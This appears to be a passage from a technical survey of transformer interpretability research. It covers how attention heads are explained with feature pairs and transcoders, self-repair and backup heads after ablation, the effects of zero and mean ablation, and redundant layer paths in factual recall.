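A list of feature pairs explains only one attention score, but the same head may do something else on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads from Haiku on a broad range of texts. None of the strongest examples for the head that picks multiple-choice answers were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to retrieve whatever content the model had marked as relevant, including the label in a sentiment task. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behaviour but aren't sure, partly because they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

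Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the strongest pair was a feature for "1" and one for the following digits, which suggests that the head should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the feature pairs had not shown.

The token a head attends to can be misleading too. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a", and the later head seems to detect places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27.

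Several projects are looking for more general descriptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) writes a head's computation as weighted rules that link a feature at one position to a feature at another, much like skip-trigrams with features in place of tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A high attention score then means the query and key align within one of these parts.

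### Replacing attention as well

A more ambitious approach replaces attention itself with learned features. Multitoken transcoders, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, give each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried them but preferred autoencoders because the transcoders' errors built up across layers. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with a replacement for attention called Lorsa. Selecting an attention feature in these graphs shows the pairs of query and key features that explain where it attends.

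In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace every layer of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. One handles queries and keys, another handles the values that heads copy, and the last handles the feed-forward layers. The first kind has separate features for queries and keys, and approximates the attention score of head $h$ between positions $t$ and $s$ as

$$\hat{S}_{h,t,s} = \frac{1}{8}\Big(b^Q_h + \sum_i a^Q_{t,i}\,u^Q_{i,h}\Big)\cdot\Big(b^K_h + \sum_j a^K_{s,j}\,u^K_{j,h}\Big)$$

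where $a$ is a feature's activity, $u$ is the vector it contributes to a head's query or key, and $b$ is a constant. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more needed in later layers. Multiplying out the brackets gives 100 to 400 feature pairs for each score, plus the terms with constants. That is few enough to rank and inspect, at least for one head and two positions.

The product $u^Q_{i,h}\cdot u^K_{j,h}$ is the same on every prompt, so this design could lead to general rules about what a head attends to. It could also have the problem described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where large weights connect things that never matter together.

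GPT-2 is a convenient test case because it is small and its position vectors are in the residual stream, where the query and key features can read them. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the contribution of a query-key feature pair changes with distance. A replacement for attention also has to be accurate, because softmax magnifies errors. If the approximation raises one position's score by 1 and leaves the others alone, that position's weight relative to each of them grows by a factor of about 2.7. The head then copies a different mixture of tokens, which changes the input to every later transcoder.

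## What other parts do when one is removed

When a component is ablated, later layers can make up for part of what was removed. This is called self-repair, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the component contributed nothing.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The first clear case came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" to finish a sentence about John giving her a bottle of milk. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these "backup name movers".

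Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main name movers reduced this gap only to 2.29, so a simple ablation would attribute 11% of the original gap to them. But the removal raised the direct contribution of the eight known backups from 0.57 to 1.68. When the backups were also held at their normal outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57.

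Backup heads are hard to find in advance, because a head that does nothing until another one fails looks the same in the intact model as a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranked heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Across a wider range of circuits, the scores agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation of 0.12).

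McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole layers of a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, even though it also includes any damage to later layers.

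In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", removing one attention layer made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. The late feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading token down, did so less once the attention that promoted it was gone. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing an attention layer that adds 2.0 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6, which would understate the layer's contribution.

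### Where the repair comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate for a missing part because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues saw this self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour models with backup components, but they have no direct evidence for this.

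Some of the repair needs no spare component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models on ordinary text and found that normalisation alone restores part of the loss. Let $S$ be the number that the final normalisation divides by before the ablation and $S'$ the number afterwards. If no other component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

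$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and everything left in the vector counts for more. Suppose the logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, and more than half of the head's effect has come back. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, normalisation made up for around 30% of that effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as rough, because self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

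Compensation for a removed part also comes from components that oppose each other. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit drops by only 0.3. On any given token, a few neurons account for much of this compensation. In Llama 7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, the neurons involved differed from one text to the next.

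Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer may start from a draft of the prediction and reduce the remaining error. Several heads could then copy a name, but normally the earliest would do so and leave a signal that the name has been copied. The backup heads copied names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this explanation. However, previous-token heads and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, which is evidence against it.

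Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing reacts to the ablation at all. In their account, the compensating components are counterweights that push against another component all the time, and removing that component only releases them. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activity, $\lambda = 1$, to their activity on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, $\lambda = -1$. At each step they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. The contribution was close to a straight line:

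$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, so their contribution grew as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line with a sudden rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

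This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for true-or-false questions, the only task tested in the larger models. The 52 components may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, the backup response grew gradually as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, as the counterweight account predicts. But deleting the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input did not trigger the backups, so they probably respond to changes in other components in between.

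Estimates of how much normalisation contributes differ widely. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to it, while Rushing and Nanda's estimate is 30%. Differences between the interventions probably explain much of the gap, since replacing a neuron's value with its value from a nearly identical sentence does not necessarily shorten the vector. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

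### The replacement value as a source of damage

Self-repair makes some drops too small, while others are too large because later layers process the replacement value as if it were real. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information in the original value about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

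To separate them, they searched for the constant that does the least damage across many prompts. No constant contains information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from using zero or the average instead of the best constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small with the John and Mary task. The last column below shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from swapping in other names.

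| Replacement | Damage to the median component, best constant = 1 | Rank correlation with swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Output on another prompt from the task | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Average output | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Output on the same prompt with other names | 1.1 | – |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.91 |

For the median component, about eight ninths of the damage from zeroing came from the zero itself. Zeroing also changes which components look important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance when the researchers zeroed the rest of the model than when they replaced it with averages. The best constant has the opposite bias. Because the search for it minimises damage, it may be the value for which backup components compensate most, so it too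 can make an important component look unnecessary.

Setting a neuron to zero can even reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to the average, 4, removes the difference, but setting it to 0 puts it even lower than its value on false statements. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, that is $\lambda = -4$ when the statement is true and $\lambda = 4$ when it is false, so the ablated model may do worse on true statements and better on false ones. Rushing and Nanda found a related effect in the last layer of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, where only normalisation can change in response to a missing head. Zeroing one head sometimes raised the logit that the head was supporting.

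Swapping the names keeps the model closest to a normal state and is the best of the three common choices for this task. But like any patch between similar prompts, it misses components that do the same job in both prompts.

### Several routes to the same fact

The backups in GPT-2 small act at the end of the prompt. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for redundancy at the subject, where earlier layers add facts to the name's representation. They searched for small sets of layers that are enough to produce the answer. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

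The first operation, called locking, copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every higher layer, so that these vectors stop changing. The earliest layer where the model still outputs "German" after locking is the point after which the name needs no further processing.

The other operation, isolating, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English", and save the vectors at the name. They then send Merkel's embedding through only a chosen set of layers, each taking the output of the previous layer in the set. At the skipped layers, they put in the vectors for Gates, so later tokens can only get information about Gates from those layers. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers are not necessary.

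The search always takes the longest jump that keeps the answer, and the layers it stops at form a path. In the paper's illustration, locking works at layer 9. Sending the embedding straight to layer 5 gives "English", but sending it to layer 4 gives "German", so the search goes to layer 4 first. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8.

The researchers looked for an alternative path by repeating the search without requiring it to finish by the locked layer. The results cover 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly.

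| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

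Not counting the embedding, the main path has about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen, so no single layer supplies a typical fact. Non-contiguous paths, which skip layers, are more common in Qwen than in LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths include every layer up to the last one needed. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

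The vector at the end of a path often isn't enough to produce the answer. When the researchers kept Merkel's vector from that point on but used Gates's vectors in all the earlier layers, LLaMA stopped giving the answer on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens must therefore also use the name's vectors from partway along the path, which the three-step account of recall doesn't include.

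Removing a layer from the intact model can have little effect even when the main path depends on that layer, because another route may still lead to the answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the spread of these routes over several layers also explains why edits often work in layers that tracing doesn't identify.

It is less clear how much of this redundancy the model normally uses. The researchers say the alternative paths may be leftovers from training that play no part in an ordinary run. Testing one involves feeding a raw embedding or an early vector into a much later layer, which never happens in normal use. The locations also depend on the test. When the skipped layers received the latest vector from the path instead of Gates's vectors, the main paths hardly changed, but the alternatives ended about three to four layers later, at layers 17.73 and 20.87 on average.

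The search is greedy, meaning it never undoes a jump. A model with 32 layers has over four billion possible sets of layers, and the method finds at most two paths per prompt, so there may be many more paths. The method also counts a jump as successful if "German" stays the top answer, even if its probability falls sharply. Every step uses a whole layer, attention and feed-forward together, so the paths can't show which of the two supplies the fact.

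### Removing attention or feed-forward output from a given depth

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) removed either the attention output or the feed-forward output of every layer from a chosen one onward in the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They show results for two prompts.

One experiment used the text "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods", removed attention at every position except the last, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions after words in the middle. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain. After "recognition", the intact model had an entropy of 2.07 nats. Removing attention from layer 1 onwards raised this to 9.84, and removing it from layer 12 onwards raised it to 2.60, but removing it from layer 20 onwards lowered it to 1.81. After "symbolic", removal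 from layer 12 onwards still changed the entropy by 2.37 nats, and removal from layer 20 onwards changed it by 0.15. The two predictions therefore became insensitive to further attention at different depths.

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that late attention matters less for many tokens. The shrinking effect is weak evidence for this, because starting the removal later also removes attention from fewer layers. A fairer test compares removing attention with removing feed-forward layers over the same range. The next table shows this comparison for the last token of "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", this time with removal at every position. A rank of 1 means that the intact model's top choice is still ranked first.

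| Removed from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without feed-forward | Entropy change without attention (nats) | Entropy change without feed-forward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

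Removing only the last feed-forward layer still changed entropy three times as much as removing only the last attention layer. From layer 8 onwards, however, the original top token ranks about as high without feed-forward output as without attention, and at layer 12 it ranks higher. On this prompt, the later feed-forward layers seem to affect the model's confidence more than which token it ranks first. Much of the damage in the first row comes from removing the first feed-forward layer, which works almost like a second embedding in Pythia. Keeping that layer improves the original top token's rank from 29,138 to 29.

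All of these tests used zeros, the replacement most likely to push a model into an unfamiliar state, and Nishikawa and colleagues have not yet repeated them with averages. The prompt in the table is also a weak test of attention, because common words such as "you" and "the" often follow "when" whatever came before. A fairer test of late attention would use a prompt like "The capital of France is", where the answer depends on an earlier word.
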